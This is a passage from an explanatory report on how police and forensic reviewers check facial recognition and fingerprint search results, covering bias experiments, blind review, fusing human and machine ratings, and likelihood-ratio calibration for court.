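The table shows the share of target-absent lists on which people chose somebody. In the bottom row, false choices nearly doubled when percentages appeared and rose further when people were told to ignore them. But the test of whether percentages matter more in some layouts than in others (the interaction between layout and percentages) was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

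With only 20 people in each group, that test could easily miss a real effect. The published variance gives a rough margin of error of 18 points either way for the difference between any two groups. The rise from 24% to 52% exceeds that margin and would remain significant after correcting for the nine possible comparisons within rows, but not for all 36 possible pairs of groups. The overall effect of percentages is also uncertain. Averaged over the layouts, false choices went from 31% without percentages to 38% with them and 40% with the instruction. The margin on each of those differences is about 10 points, so percentages may have no effect or may cause many more false accusations.

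Naser and colleagues' results don't support their general conclusion that telling people to disregard percentages is "psychologically untenable". In the simultaneous layout, the group given that instruction got 73% of lists right, the best result of all nine groups. The researchers based their conclusion partly on how often people clicked to compare a face with the target. People who saw one face at a time and were told to ignore the percentages did this 47 times over the ten lists, compared with 27 times in the other two groups with that layout. More comparisons were weakly correlated with more wrong choices (0.22). The researchers attribute this to the mental effort of ignoring a number, but people who are struggling with a list would probably compare more faces anyway.

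The case for the simultaneous layout also depends on showing percentages. Without them, the three layouts scored 65%, 63% and 65%, so an agency that hides percentages might gain nothing from changing the layout. The time limit may also have contributed, since someone viewing 50 separate screens in three and a half minutes has about four seconds for each, including clicking.

Several other features of the experiment limit what can be concluded from its results. Police officers compare photographs, whereas these volunteers worked mostly from memory. Even the group that made the most side-by-side comparisons made fewer than one for every ten faces it could have seen. Some of the faces were AI-generated variations on real people, and all were white and facing the camera, unlike the people in SARI's gallery or the stills that officers upload. The paper doesn't report where the target ranked on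 the lists that included it, so readers can't tell whether following the percentages would have helped. Every group's lists came from the software's ranking, so the experiment tested the percentages but not the ranking.

### Random scores and an invented criminal record

For *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Cecelia Stewart and Jeff Kukucka recruited 149 US adults online. In one task, each person compared an image of a robbery suspect from real surveillance footage with three candidates supposedly found by a face search. The researchers made up the candidates' scores (98, 90 and 84) and assigned them at random, so a score carried no information about the face. None of the candidates was the suspect.

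On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the candidate with a score of 98 at 4.21 for resemblance to the suspect, the one with 90 at 3.58 and the one with 84 at 3.20. But the scores had no detectable effect on whom they accused. Of the 110 people who picked somebody, about a third picked each candidate. The margin of error on those shares is around nine points, so the experiment may have missed a modest effect. The scores also may not have caused the difference in ratings, because the first candidate on the page always had the 98 and the last always had the 84. People may have favoured whichever face came first. A list like SARI's combines score and position in the same way.

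The other task replaced scores with biographical details, again assigned at random. One candidate had convictions for similar crimes, one was in prison during the robbery, and one had served in the US Coast Guard. These details did affect the choice. Of the 84 people who picked somebody, 51% chose the man with the convictions, 26% the man in prison and 23% the coast guard veteran.

So 22 people accused a man who, according to the text beside his photograph, couldn't have committed the crime. Stewart and Kukucka suspect these people noticed the word "prison" but not the dates. A prison record can rule a candidate out, but a reviewer who reads it while comparing faces may take it as a sign of guilt. SARI's list gives names as well as photographs, according to Carrer, and officers can also search the other information stored with each portrait.

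The experiment doesn't prove that biographies influence people more than scores do. The candidates in the biography task were all black, and those in the score task were all white. Most participants were white and may have found the black faces harder to compare, and harder comparisons tend to leave more room for bias. Many participants also paid little attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item check of what they had read.

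None of the lists included the person being searched for, so anyone who chose a face was wrong. In the score task, 74% of people chose a face, compared with 57% in the biography task. The design can't show whether a genuine score would have helped them find the right person.

### Fingerprint examiners with a rearranged list

The best evidence about ranking comes from fingerprint examiners. A search for a crime-scene mark returns a ranked list of prints, much as a face search returns a ranked list of faces. In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) studied how such lists influence examiners. The details below come from the fuller report by Dror and Wertheim (2011), *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*.

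The researchers included the test in the ordinary casework of 23 qualified examiners, who didn't know they were taking part. Each examiner received 160 marks of medium or low quality, with a list of 10 or 20 candidates for each. The researchers left the matching print off most lists. On the rest, they put it first, near the top, near the bottom or last, and different examiners saw the same match in different positions. The examiners had to reach a conclusion on every candidate print, making 55,200 comparisons in total.

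False identifications were very rare, but the 49 that occurred clustered in the first two positions. As many as 37 may have been misclicks, since the examiner had marked two or more prints on the same list as matches. The other 12 were also concentrated near the top. Some clustering is expected, because the software puts the most similar prints first and those are the easiest to mistake for a match. Dror and Wertheim reply that examiners sometimes chose a wrong print near the top when the right one was further down. Similarity could still explain these errors, since a close look-alike could fool an examiner whatever else is on the list.

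The evidence on missed matches is easier to interpret because it compares the same pair of prints in different positions. Examiners missed 27% of the matches, and the position of the matching print made no overall difference to how often they missed it. But they spent longer on a match when it came first, and when they judged quickly, they were more likely to miss a match lower on the list. The ranking seems to have influenced where they put their effort.

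Changing the scores had less influence than changing the order. In two more experiments, the researchers spread the scores further apart, which had no reliable overall effect on misses. They also shuffled the prints while leaving the scores in place, so a print could appear with another print's score. This raised the odds of missing a match by nearly half in one experiment and made no difference in the other.

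The participants were trained people who thought they were doing real work, which was not the case in either face experiment. However, the database held only about 3,000 sets of prints, so a high rank had fewer chances to mislead them than in a search of ten million faces.

### Hiding the percentages and shuffling the faces

Stewart and Kukucka suggest that agencies hide scores, shuffle the candidates and remove biographical details. Hiding the percentages prevents reviewers from mistaking them for probabilities. But on a system that always returns 50 faces, it may also remove the only hint that the right person isn't in the gallery, which is a low percentage at the top of the list. The Rome experiment tested hidden percentages on faces, and its results slightly favour hiding them, but not reliably.

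Even when the numbers are hidden, the order of the list shows the reviewer which face the software rated highest. Shuffling the faces removes this clue. It takes no extra time if officers examine all 50 faces, as SARI's procedure requires, but if their attention fades, it could make them miss many more culprits. Suppose an officer looks carefully at only the first ten faces, and the software puts an enrolled culprit in its top ten 90% of the time. With a ranked list, the officer looks carefully at the culprit in 90% of those searches. If all 50 faces are shuffled, the figure falls to 20%. Shuffling only the top ten and leaving the rest below would keep it at 90% while hiding which face came first.

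White and colleagues shuffled every list in their passport test, which shows that people can work with shuffled faces. The test included no ranked lists for comparison, so it doesn't show whether shuffling helps. Dror and Wertheim say that a random order would be simple to provide for fingerprints, but that it is "far from clear" whether it is warranted, because the ranking may help examiners more than it misleads them. According to Gibb and Riemen's *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (2023), the Dutch national police are considering both measures for fingerprints but want more research first. The police already hide names and most case details from examiners. With faces, hiding a candidate's biography from the reviewer needn't mean missing an alibi, because a detective could check the candidate's whereabouts after the review.

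Stewart and Kukucka also propose showing candidates one at a time, an idea borrowed from research on witness line-ups. The Rome results do not support this when percentages are shown.

### Recording a judgement before the score appears

A system could hide the score until the reviewer has recorded an answer. The reviewer could still change the answer after seeing the score, but the file would show both versions. This follows a scheme called linear sequential unmasking, in which an examiner never sees irrelevant information and sees useful but potentially biasing information as late as possible. Stewart and Kukucka accept that this approach may not prevent bias, but it would let a supervisor or a court see when the score had changed a reviewer's answer.

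Before seeing any candidates, the reviewer could also record whether the probe image is good enough to use. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim found that examiners were more willing to call a fingerprint mark suitable when another print was beside it, even though that print came from someone else. A blurred still might likewise seem clearer when a plausible face is next to it.

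The main drawback is the extra time. Rating all 50 faces before the percentages appear would take far longer than recording one choice, though the full ratings would show more about how the score influences reviewers. Researchers have tested the idea on single pairs of faces, with the system giving a plain verdict. In the German experiment described earlier, people who judged first and then reconsidered did no better at catching the system's mistakes than people who saw the verdict from the start. The approach may therefore be more useful for the record it creates than for improving the reviewer's final answer.

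Such a record would suit the human review that Micozzi, a lawyer, asked the Italian parliament to require in *Relazione per l'audizione Schema di decreto legislativo A.G. n. 418* (2026). The draft decree on police AI treated a system's output as support for a human decision, but Micozzi wanted the review to be independent, documented and carried out by trained staff who are free to reject the output. The cabinet approved the decree with changes on 4 August, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026).

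### A second reviewer who hasn't seen the first answer

In the illustrative search of ten million faces at the start, only 28% of the faces that the reviewer accepted were right. Suppose a second reviewer with the same error rates judges independently, and the police act only on faces that both accept. The average search then leaves 0.304 right faces and 0.1 wrong ones, so about 75% are right. However, requiring both reviewers to agree raises the share of right faces rejected from 20% to 36%.

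The gain depends on the second reviewer making different mistakes from the first. If half of the wrong faces that fooled the first reviewer also fool the second, only 38% of the accepted faces are right. Some shared mistakes are unavoidable because some people look alike, and the second reviewer would share more of them if they knew the first reviewer's answer. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, found that outside information influenced lay people verifying fingerprint comparisons, and concluded that it can influence some specialists too.

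Having reviewers work independently requires more staff. When a Dutch fingerprint search produces a possible match, two more examiners analyse the mark without seeing each other's work. If they disagree, three others may take over, and Gibb and Riemen count up to eight examiners on a single mark. Even then, the verifiers can guess that an earlier examiner thought the print matched, because the system sends them only the print that examiner chose. A face unit could avoid this by giving the second reviewer the whole candidate list, or by mixing in pairs that the first reviewer had rejected.

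Balsdon and colleagues' results suggest that a second independent opinion helps with faces, since averaging several students' ratings improved accuracy. Neither face experiment in this section included a second reviewer, so neither measured how much of this benefit would be lost if the second reviewer knew the first reviewer's answer.

### Adding faces known to be innocent

In ordinary casework, a reviewer who picks the wrong face may never find out. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding people to the candidate list who can't be the culprit, such as look-alikes who died before the crime. Choosing one of them would definitely be a mistake but would harm nobody, and over many searches the agency could estimate how often its reviewers choose wrongly.

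If an agency adds ten such faces to a list of 50, and they look as much like the culprit as the other wrong candidates do, about one false choice in six should fall on an added face. The agency can therefore expect to miss about five mistakes for every one it catches this way. If the added faces are less convincing than the rest, reviewers will pass over them and the agency will underestimate its error rate. To find convincing ones, it would probably have to run a second search, through portraits of people the police can rule out.

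The added faces also make the reviewer's job harder. Longer lists produced more false alarms and fewer hits in Heyer and colleagues' experiments, so replacing the lowest-ranked candidates would be safer than extending the list. An agency could also run the check on only a sample of searches. The two face experiments show that this kind of check can measure false accusations, which the researchers could count only because they knew which faces were innocent. The experiments don't show whether reviewers become more careful when they know that some faces are there to test them.

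## Averaging an examiner's rating with the machine's score

In the procedures described so far, a person makes the final decision, usually after seeing the machine's output. In *fusion*, the person rates a pair of faces without seeing the machine's score for the same pair, and a formula combines the two numbers, usually by averaging them. Nobody has to decide whether to trust the machine. In published tests, the average has often been more accurate than either the person or the machine alone, but including a person who is much less accurate than the machine makes the result worse.

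### Twenty pairs and three months to compare them

The original comparison is *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018). It tested 184 people and four neural networks on the same 20 pairs of photographs, of which 12 showed the same person and 8 showed two different people. The researchers chose pairs that older software and earlier volunteers had often got wrong. They used only 20 because facial examiners had said they were willing to compare about that many over three months. Everyone except the students had three months to finish, and the examiners and reviewers used their own laboratories' tools.

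| Group | People tested | Median AUC | Algorithm with the closest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | Best 2017 algorithm (0.96) |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | Second 2017 algorithm (0.85) |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | Second 2017 algorithm (0.85) |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 2016 algorithm (0.76) |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | 2015 algorithm (0.68) |

Taking one of the 12 same-person pairs and one of the 8 different-person pairs gives 96 possible comparisons. The best algorithm rated the same-person pair as more alike in 92 of them, and the median examiner did so in about 89. Even so, 35% of the examiners did better than the algorithm.

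The researchers then converted each algorithm's scores to the seven-point scale that people had used and averaged them with each examiner's ratings. One examiner plus the best algorithm had a median AUC of 1.0, so at least half of the 57 combinations put all 96 in the right order. This was reliably better than averaging two examiners. The 2016 algorithm and the second 2017 algorithm each helped about as much as a second examiner, while the 2015 algorithm didn't help. Without an algorithm, reaching a median of 1.0 took four examiners or three super-recognisers. Ten students together reached only 0.88, which was lower than one typical examiner.

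Decisions can still be wrong when the AUC is 1.0. Somebody has to choose the average rating above which a pair counts as a match, and a cut-off that separates these 20 pairs perfectly might misclassify some of the next 20.

Averaging also reduced confident errors, which matter most in court because they can convict someone. Examiners gave their strongest "same person" rating to 0.9% of different-person pairs, or about four of their 456 judgements. Averaging one person's rating with the best algorithm's score reduced confident errors more than averaging two people's ratings did.

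### Putting a rating and a score on one scale

Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, asked whose ratings are worth averaging with a machine's. They reanalysed the 2018 test and an older one. In the older test, 73 people (27 examiners, 32 students and 14 untrained people attending a meeting on facial identification) had 30 seconds to judge each of 84 pairs, half of which showed the same person. They rated each pair from 1 (sure it's the same person) to 5 (sure they're different people).

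The machine's output for a pair was the distance s between its two templates, so a larger number meant less alike. This formula stretches the distances to fit the human scale:

ŝ = (s − s_min)/(s_max − s_min) × (h_max − h_min) + h_min

Here s_min and s_max are the smallest and largest distances in the test, and h_min and h_max are the lowest and highest human ratings. If the distances run from 0 to 1 and the ratings from 1 to 5, a distance of 0.2 becomes 0.2 × 4 + 1 = 1.8. Averaging this with a human rating of 4 gives 2.9. The result is near the middle of the scale because the machine's score indicated similar faces, while the person thought they probably belonged to different people.

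A made-up set of four pairs shows how averaging can correct both partners.

| Pair | Truth | Person | Machine, rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Same | 2 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| B | Same | 4 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| C | Different | 5 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| D | Different | 3 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

The person wrongly rates pair B as less alike than pair D, and the machine makes the same kind of mistake with A and C. Each has an AUC of 0.75. The averages rank both same-person pairs as more alike than both different-person pairs, for an AUC of 1.0.

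The formula has some practical weaknesses. It takes the smallest and largest distances from the test itself, so one unusually large distance would squeeze all the others together. A single pair from a real case has no range of its own, so a laboratory would have to take one from a fixed reference set. People also use rating scales differently. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used the whole scale while super-recognisers' answers clustered towards the confident ends. In the example above, answering 5 instead of 4 would move the average from 2.9 to 3.4. A plain average therefore gives more influence to people who tend to give confident answers.

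### Partners of similar accuracy

To measure the benefit of averaging, Phillips and colleagues subtracted the AUC of the better partner from the AUC of the average. A positive result means that averaging beat using the better partner's answers alone. The benefit shrank steadily as the gap in accuracy between person and machine grew, both on the 84-pair test (correlation −0.90) and on the 2018 test (−0.85). Pairs of people showed the same pattern a little less strongly (−0.74 and −0.70). Under what the researchers call the *proximal accuracy rule*, two judgements should be combined only when the partners are about equally accurate. Earlier studies had found the same pattern among doctors diagnosing breast and skin cancer.

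The −0.90 correlation is less surprising than it looks, because it mostly reflects the fact that less accurate people make worse averages. Everyone was paired with the same machine, and most people were less accurate than it, so the size of the gap largely reflects how inaccurate the person was. It's more useful to know how inaccurate a person can be and still help.

The researchers therefore tried a range of cut-offs. For each one, they averaged the machine's score with the rating of each person whose AUC was within that distance of the machine's, and used the machine's score alone for everyone else. The best cut-off was 0.092 on the 84-pair test, so a person with an AUC of 0.855 could still improve the results of a machine with an AUC of 0.947. On the 2018 test, the best cut-off was 0.188, so a person at 0.770 could help a machine at 0.958.

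| Who judges | Mean AUC, 84-pair test | Mean AUC, 2018 test |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Two people paired at random | 0.946 | 0.874 |
| Two people paired for the best result | 0.973 | 0.961 |
| Everyone averaged with the machine | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Selective fusion | 0.969 | 0.975 |

Averaging each person's rating with the machine's score raised the mean AUC on the 84-pair test, but 18 of the 73 combinations (25%) did worse than the machine alone, and the worst had an AUC of 0.874. On the 2018 test, the mean was lower than the machine's own AUC because some very inaccurate people pulled it down. The median combination still beat the machine, with an AUC of 0.969. Selective fusion left out the least accurate people, and on both tests it put about two fifths fewer comparisons in the wrong order than the machine did.

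The best pairs of people look competitive, especially on the 84-pair test, but the researchers formed those pairs knowing how well each would score. Staff paired at random would have done no better than the machine on one test and much worse on the other.

### Mistakes that cancel and mistakes that don't

A simple model explains why the gap matters. Suppose the person's ratings and the machine's scores are equally noisy, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The sensitivity of the average is then

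d′(average) = (d′(person) + d′(machine)) / √(2 + 2ρ)

When the errors are unrelated, a pair that looks misleadingly alike to the person usually won't mislead the machine in the same way, so averaging dilutes the mistake. When the errors are identical, averaging leaves them as they were. The average beats the machine only if

d′(person) / d′(machine) > √(2 + 2ρ) − 1

For the average to beat the machine alone, the person needs at least 41% of the machine's sensitivity if their errors are unrelated, and 73% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the machine has an AUC of 0.947, the person needs an AUC of at least 0.75 with unrelated errors, 0.84 with a correlation of 0.3, and 0.88 with a correlation of 0.5. The measured limit of 0.855 is within that range. On the 2018 test, the measured limit of 0.770 is close to the model's 0.76 for unrelated errors.

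In the model, the rule holds partly because both partners get equal weight. If their errors are unrelated and each partner's weight is proportional to their sensitivity, a weak partner can't make the result worse. For example, a person with an AUC of 0.75 adds nothing to the 0.947 machine in a plain average, but raises the combined AUC to about 0.960 if the machine's score gets 2.4 times the weight. However, someone has to estimate the weights. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* describes a model that estimates both partners' accuracy and the correlation between them from past cases. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, used a similar approach for classifying images, and allowed for differences in how people and algorithms express confidence. Neither approach would work well for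 an examiner with only a few dozen answers on record.

Several studies suggest that people and machines make different mistakes with faces. In 2018, Phillips and colleagues found that adding the second 2017 algorithm to the average of an examiner and the best algorithm brought no further gain, as would happen if the two algorithms shared most of their errors. Towler and colleagues compared examiners with ten neural networks on a forensic proficiency test, also of 20 pairs. The examiners' ratings and the networks' scores had an average correlation of 0.40 on same-person pairs and −0.21 on different-person pairs, so the strangers whom examiners rated most alike tended to get lower similarity scores from the networks. Averages of people and networks almost always outperformed averages of people alone or networks alone. The negative correlation comes from only seven pairs, though, and might not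 appear with other strangers.

Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, in *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, studied many more machine errors. They ran two networks on a large set of faces, then gave online volunteers all 363 pairs that the networks had jointly got wrong and 180 that they had got right. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers averaged their answers. These panels accepted only 4.8% of the networks' 126 false matches. They did much worse on same-person pairs, rejecting about 30% of them, and their errors tended to be on pairs that the networks had also missed.

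Carragher and Hancock found a similar pattern, so fusion, like a human check, should do more to prevent false matches than misses. But some false matches fool both people and machines, and the proportion of an algorithm's false matches that also fooled Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers varied nearly twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy. The researchers' advice to choose a system partly by how many of its errors people can catch therefore applies to fusion too.

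### Why people who see the verdict first do worse

The volunteers in the earlier experiments on aided accuracy also had both their own eyes and an accurate system, but on average they were less accurate than the system. The model gives a rough estimate of how well they would have done if someone had averaged their unaided ratings with the system's scores.

In one of Carragher and Hancock's experiments, the system alone had a sensitivity (d′) of 2.9, and people who saw its verdicts reached 2.3. Averaging people's own ratings equally with the system's scores would have given about 3.3 if their errors were unrelated, or 2.9 if the errors correlated at 0.3. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, the system was too far ahead of people for an equal average to beat it, but the average would have been right about 87% to 90% of the time, compared with the volunteers' 78.9%. These estimates are rough because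 both teams created some of the system's mistakes by reversing correct verdicts, and no study has tested the same people with both methods, averaging and showing them the verdicts.

Averaging with a fixed formula avoids two of the problems in those experiments. People gave a very accurate system too little weight, whereas an average gives it the same weight every time. An average also keeps information that a verdict leaves out. The person's rating largely decides the result when they are nearly certain and the score is borderline, and the score largely decides it when the person is guessing and the score is extreme.

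Keeping the judgements separate also avoids counting the machine's score twice. If an examiner's rating has already moved towards the score, averaging the two counts the score again. Separate judgements may matter less when both come from people. According to Phillips and colleagues, discussing a pair of faces improves two people's accuracy about as much as averaging their separate ratings.

### Knowing how accurate each person is

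To apply the proximal accuracy rule, an agency must know each examiner's accuracy, which a short test measures imprecisely. For someone with a true AUC of 0.85, a standard approximation gives a margin of error of about ±0.17 on a test like the 2018 one and about ±0.08 on the 84-pair test. Both margins are nearly as large as the cut-offs (0.188 and 0.092). Reducing the margin to ±0.03 would take more than 600 pairs. Reviewers who decide in under a minute could complete that many over a few weeks, but forensic examiners who spend days on one comparison could not.

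The published gains from selective fusion are also probably too high. The researchers chose each cut-off because it gave the best result on a test, then reported that result. They also used the same answers to judge who was accurate enough to include. Someone who did well by chance on those 20 or 84 pairs would be included, but might do worse on the next set. It would be fairer to choose the cut-off and the people using one set of faces, then measure the benefit on another. Many reviewers, such as one whose AUC is 0.15 below the machine's, would be included under one of the two cut-offs but not the other.

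Accuracy also depends on the photographs. The 2015 network used in the 84-pair test had an AUC of 0.947 there but only 0.68 on the 2018 test, no better than a typical student. It could improve on most people's ratings in the first test but could not help an examiner in the second. An agency would have to measure the accuracy of both its examiners and its software on images like those in its own casework. Both tests used fairly clear photographs, so their cut-offs may not apply to stills from a security camera.

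Both tests also used single pairs, which the machine being tested hadn't selected. In a police search, averaging the examiner's rating with the software's score would reuse the evidence that put a look-alike on the list. Since all the top candidates score high, the score also does little to separate them. Averaging with a second algorithm's score would work better, provided the second algorithm makes different mistakes from the first. Towler and colleagues similarly suggest that examiners make an independent comparison and then check it against a second network.

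### Who answers for an averaged decision

Suppose the examiner who rated a pair at 4 has to testify about it. They think the photographs probably show different people, but the combined figure of 2.9 is slightly on the "same" side of the midpoint. If they report the average, they present a conclusion they don't hold and can't explain by pointing to features of the face. If they report only their own view, the court doesn't hear about the machine's score.

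David White, a co-author of the 2018 study, told UNSW (2018) that just one examiner commonly presented a face identification in court, and called this a problem because accuracy varies so much between individuals. When NIST announced the study, it said that forensic casework did not yet combine examiners with AI. Phillips, quoted in Criminal Legal News, described interest in having examiners write the report and testify about how they combined the two.

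Such a report would be easier to defend if it gave the examiner's rating, the machine's score and the formula separately, with the date of the rating to show that it came first. The court could then see whether the two agreed. The average alone hides this, because two ratings of 3 have the same average as a 1 and a 5. An "inconclusive" rating can also make the average misleading. If an examiner gives a 3 because the image is too poor to compare, and the machine's rescaled score is 1.2, the average is 2.1. That looks like moderate support for a match, but all of the support comes from the machine's score. A sensible rule would leave such pairs out of the formula.

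Even a well-documented average shows only how a pair compares with other pairs on the same scale. To judge its weight as evidence, a court would still need to know how often same-person and different-person pairs get that result.

### How much an examiner can add to a better machine

The algorithms in these tests date from 2015 to 2017, and current ones are far more accurate on most images. The same model gives the lowest AUC at which a person still improves a plain average.

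| Machine's AUC | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.947 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 0.990 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

An examiner with an AUC of 0.93, the median in 2018, could still improve on a machine with an AUC of 0.990. If the examiner's errors were unrelated to the machine's, averaging would reduce the share of comparisons put in the wrong order from 1% to about 0.4%. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, the share would fall only to about 0.9%. The examiner's value would then depend less on skill than on making different mistakes from the machine.

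There is some reason to expect the overlap to grow. *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles* argues, about prediction in general, that as algorithms get more data and become more sophisticated, their predictions become more accurate and more correlated with human ones, so the best weight for the human shrinks. It makes an exception for unusual cases that past data don't cover. Edakoth and colleagues' results partly fit the argument, since the false matches that survived a strict threshold were the ones that fooled the most people. But the networks for which Towler and colleagues found a negative correlation on different-person pairs were about as accurate as examiners, so highly accurate networks don't always make human-like mistakes.

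Averaging in an examiner's rating may soon barely improve accuracy on clear passport portraits. It probably helps more with images that the software still matches poorly, as long as they show enough of the face for an examiner to judge. In 2018, Phillips and colleagues called for tests on low-quality images and video.

Another option, raised earlier, is to use people only where the machine is unsure. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues simulated this with their volunteers' answers, sending the panels the pairs with scores closest to the borderline first. Reviewing the first 10% of pairs raised overall accuracy from 93.5% to about 96.5%. The panels' answers replaced the machine's on those pairs, so the study doesn't show whether averaging the two would have raised accuracy further. Current commercial systems are more accurate than the two networks in the study, so they would leave reviewers fewer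 errors to correct.

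## Turning a similarity score into a likelihood ratio for court

Some forensic laboratories, mostly in Europe, convert the similarity score into a *likelihood ratio* for court, which states how many times more probable that score is if the images show the same person than if they show different people. They calculate it from the scores of reference pairs whose identities they know. The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends on which reference pairs the laboratory chooses, and it can badly mislead a court if investigators found the suspect through a face search.

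### Two densities and their ratio

For a similarity score s, Jacquet and Champod (2020), in *Automated face recognition in forensic science*, define the ratio as

LR(s) = f(s | same person) / f(s | different people)

Here f is a density, which measures how concentrated the scores are around s. Suppose a still from a shop camera and a police photograph of the suspect score 0.50, where the density is 1.8 for same-person pairs and 0.003 for different-person pairs. In 100,000 pairs of each kind, a laboratory would then expect about 1,800 same-person pairs and 3 different-person pairs to score between 0.50 and 0.51. The likelihood ratio is 1.8/0.003 = 600.

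A ratio of 1 means the score doesn't favour either explanation, and a ratio below 1 means it favours the explanation that the images show different people. The ratio keeps the difference between a borderline score and a very high one, which a verdict of "match" hides. It also puts scores from different products on one scale.

### Reference pairs that resemble the case

If the case compares a blurred still with a portrait, each reference pair should also consist of a blurred still and a portrait. If the laboratory used pairs of good portraits instead, hardly any same-person pairs would score as low as 0.50, so the top of the fraction would shrink and the evidence would look weaker than it is. The error can also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because poor images of different people sometimes score high against each other.

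In *From facial images of different quality to score based LR*, Ruifrok, Vergeer and Rodrigues (2022) propose measuring this problem with a confusion score, which they get by comparing the still with low-quality photographs of other people. A high score means the software can't tell this face from those in other poor-quality pictures. Sharpening the still first may not help. In *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025*, Geradts, van Lierop and Kombrink (2026) cite an experiment in which a leading image-enhancement model increased the face recognition system's errors.

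The choice of population also matters, and it depends on what the defence claims. If the defence says the robber could have been another man or a woman, Jacquet and Champod would include both sexes in the different-person pairs, even if the examiner thinks the still shows a man. They also advise against guessing ethnicity from a poor image, since lighting and image quality can change how skin and hair look.

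The laboratory then has three ways to get different-person scores.

| Method | What the laboratory compares |
|---|---|
| Anchored to the probe image | The still with photographs of other people |
| Anchored to the suspect | The suspect's photograph with photographs of other people |
| Generic | Photographs of other people with each other |

The generic method can't account for how common a face is. Suppose two cases both score 0.50, but one stranger in 1,000 scores that high against the first suspect's photograph and only one in 100,000 against the second's. The second match is much stronger evidence, yet generic reference pairs give both cases the same ratio. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) argues that score-based ratios in general have a similar flaw, because reducing two images to one number loses information about how typical their features are.

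Same-person scores ideally come from photographing the suspect again with the camera that recorded the crime. This is rarely possible, so laboratories usually rely on photographs of other people, with each pair showing the same person. Jacquet and Champod describe a small experiment that tested this substitution on five people. On average, the two methods put the evidence in the same verbal category 59% of the time, but only 28.5% of the time for two of the five people.

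### Calibration and the cost of a misleading ratio

It is hard to estimate a density as low as 0.003. If a laboratory expects three different-person pairs in the band, it might by chance find one or six, and the ratio would come out as 1,800 or 300. Laboratories therefore fit a smooth curve to all the scores. One common method, logistic regression, uses a straight line for the logarithm of the ratio:

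ln LR = a + b × s

For example, with a = −3.6 and b = 20, a score of 0.50 gives a ratio of about 600, and a score of 0.40 gives about 80. A score of 0.80 gives about 240,000, but the laboratory may have no different-person pairs with scores near 0.80 to support that ratio. Laboratories can therefore cap the ratio at a value their reference data can support.

Converting a similarity score into a likelihood ratio (LR) is called *calibration*. If it works, then in a test with equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs, the pairs with an LR of about 600 should include 600 same-person pairs for every different-person pair. The usual measure of success is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or *Cllr*. Each same-person pair receives a penalty of log₂(1 + 1/LR), and each different-person pair receives log₂(1 + LR). Cllr is the average of the two groups' mean penalties.

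| Truth | Likelihood ratio | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same person | 600 | 0.002 |
| Same person | 3 | 0.415 |
| Different people | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| Different people | 2 | 1.585 |

The mean penalties in this made-up test are 0.21 and 0.80, so Cllr is about 0.50. Perfect evidence would score 0, and a system that always gave a ratio of 1 would score 1. If the last pair had received a ratio of 20 instead of 2, its penalty would be 4.39 and Cllr would rise to 1.21, which is worse than having no system. Cllr penalizes misleading evidence much more when it is strong.

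*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) measured Cllr for eight systems, using pictures of 4,991 computer-generated people. A commercial system that forensic laboratories use had a Cllr of 0.127 on simulated security camera stills and 0.347 on simulated video. Matching the calibration to image quality lowered one open-source system's Cllr on video from 0.44 to 0.26.

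A calibration can perform well on average and still produce larger errors for some groups than others. When Geradts used one calibration for everybody, the ratios were too high for South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces and too low for European ones. The errors of the most and least favoured groups differed by a factor of more than five. The bias was in broadly the same direction in two sets of real photographs, but the gap was much smaller in the set with clearer images. Calibrating each group separately didn't improve the overall Cllr, and a laboratory would first have to establish which group the suspect belonged to.

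Cllr also covers only the images that the software could process. At its default setting, the commercial system failed to find a face in 22% of Geradts' images, mostly small faces in stills and video. A laboratory that left those images out would make the system look better than it is.

### From the ratio to the odds

A likelihood ratio changes the odds that two images show the same person, so its effect depends on the odds beforehand:

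odds afterwards = odds before × LR

Suppose the other evidence puts the odds that the suspect is the robber at 1 to 10,000. A likelihood ratio of 600 raises the odds to 600/10,000 = 0.06, a probability of 0.06/1.06, or about 6%. As in the base-rate example near the start, a match can still be probably wrong despite strong evidence. Someone who mistook "600 times more probable" for odds of 600 to 1 would put the probability at 99.8%.

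Now suppose an examiner also compares the faces and reports strong support for a match. If that opinion has a likelihood ratio of 50 and is independent of the score, the odds become 0.06 × 50 = 3 to 1, or a 75% probability. But the examiner and the software compared the same two photographs. If the suspect and the robber happen to share an unusual jawline, it could mislead the examiner and inflate the score, and multiplying 600 by 50 would then count the jawline twice.

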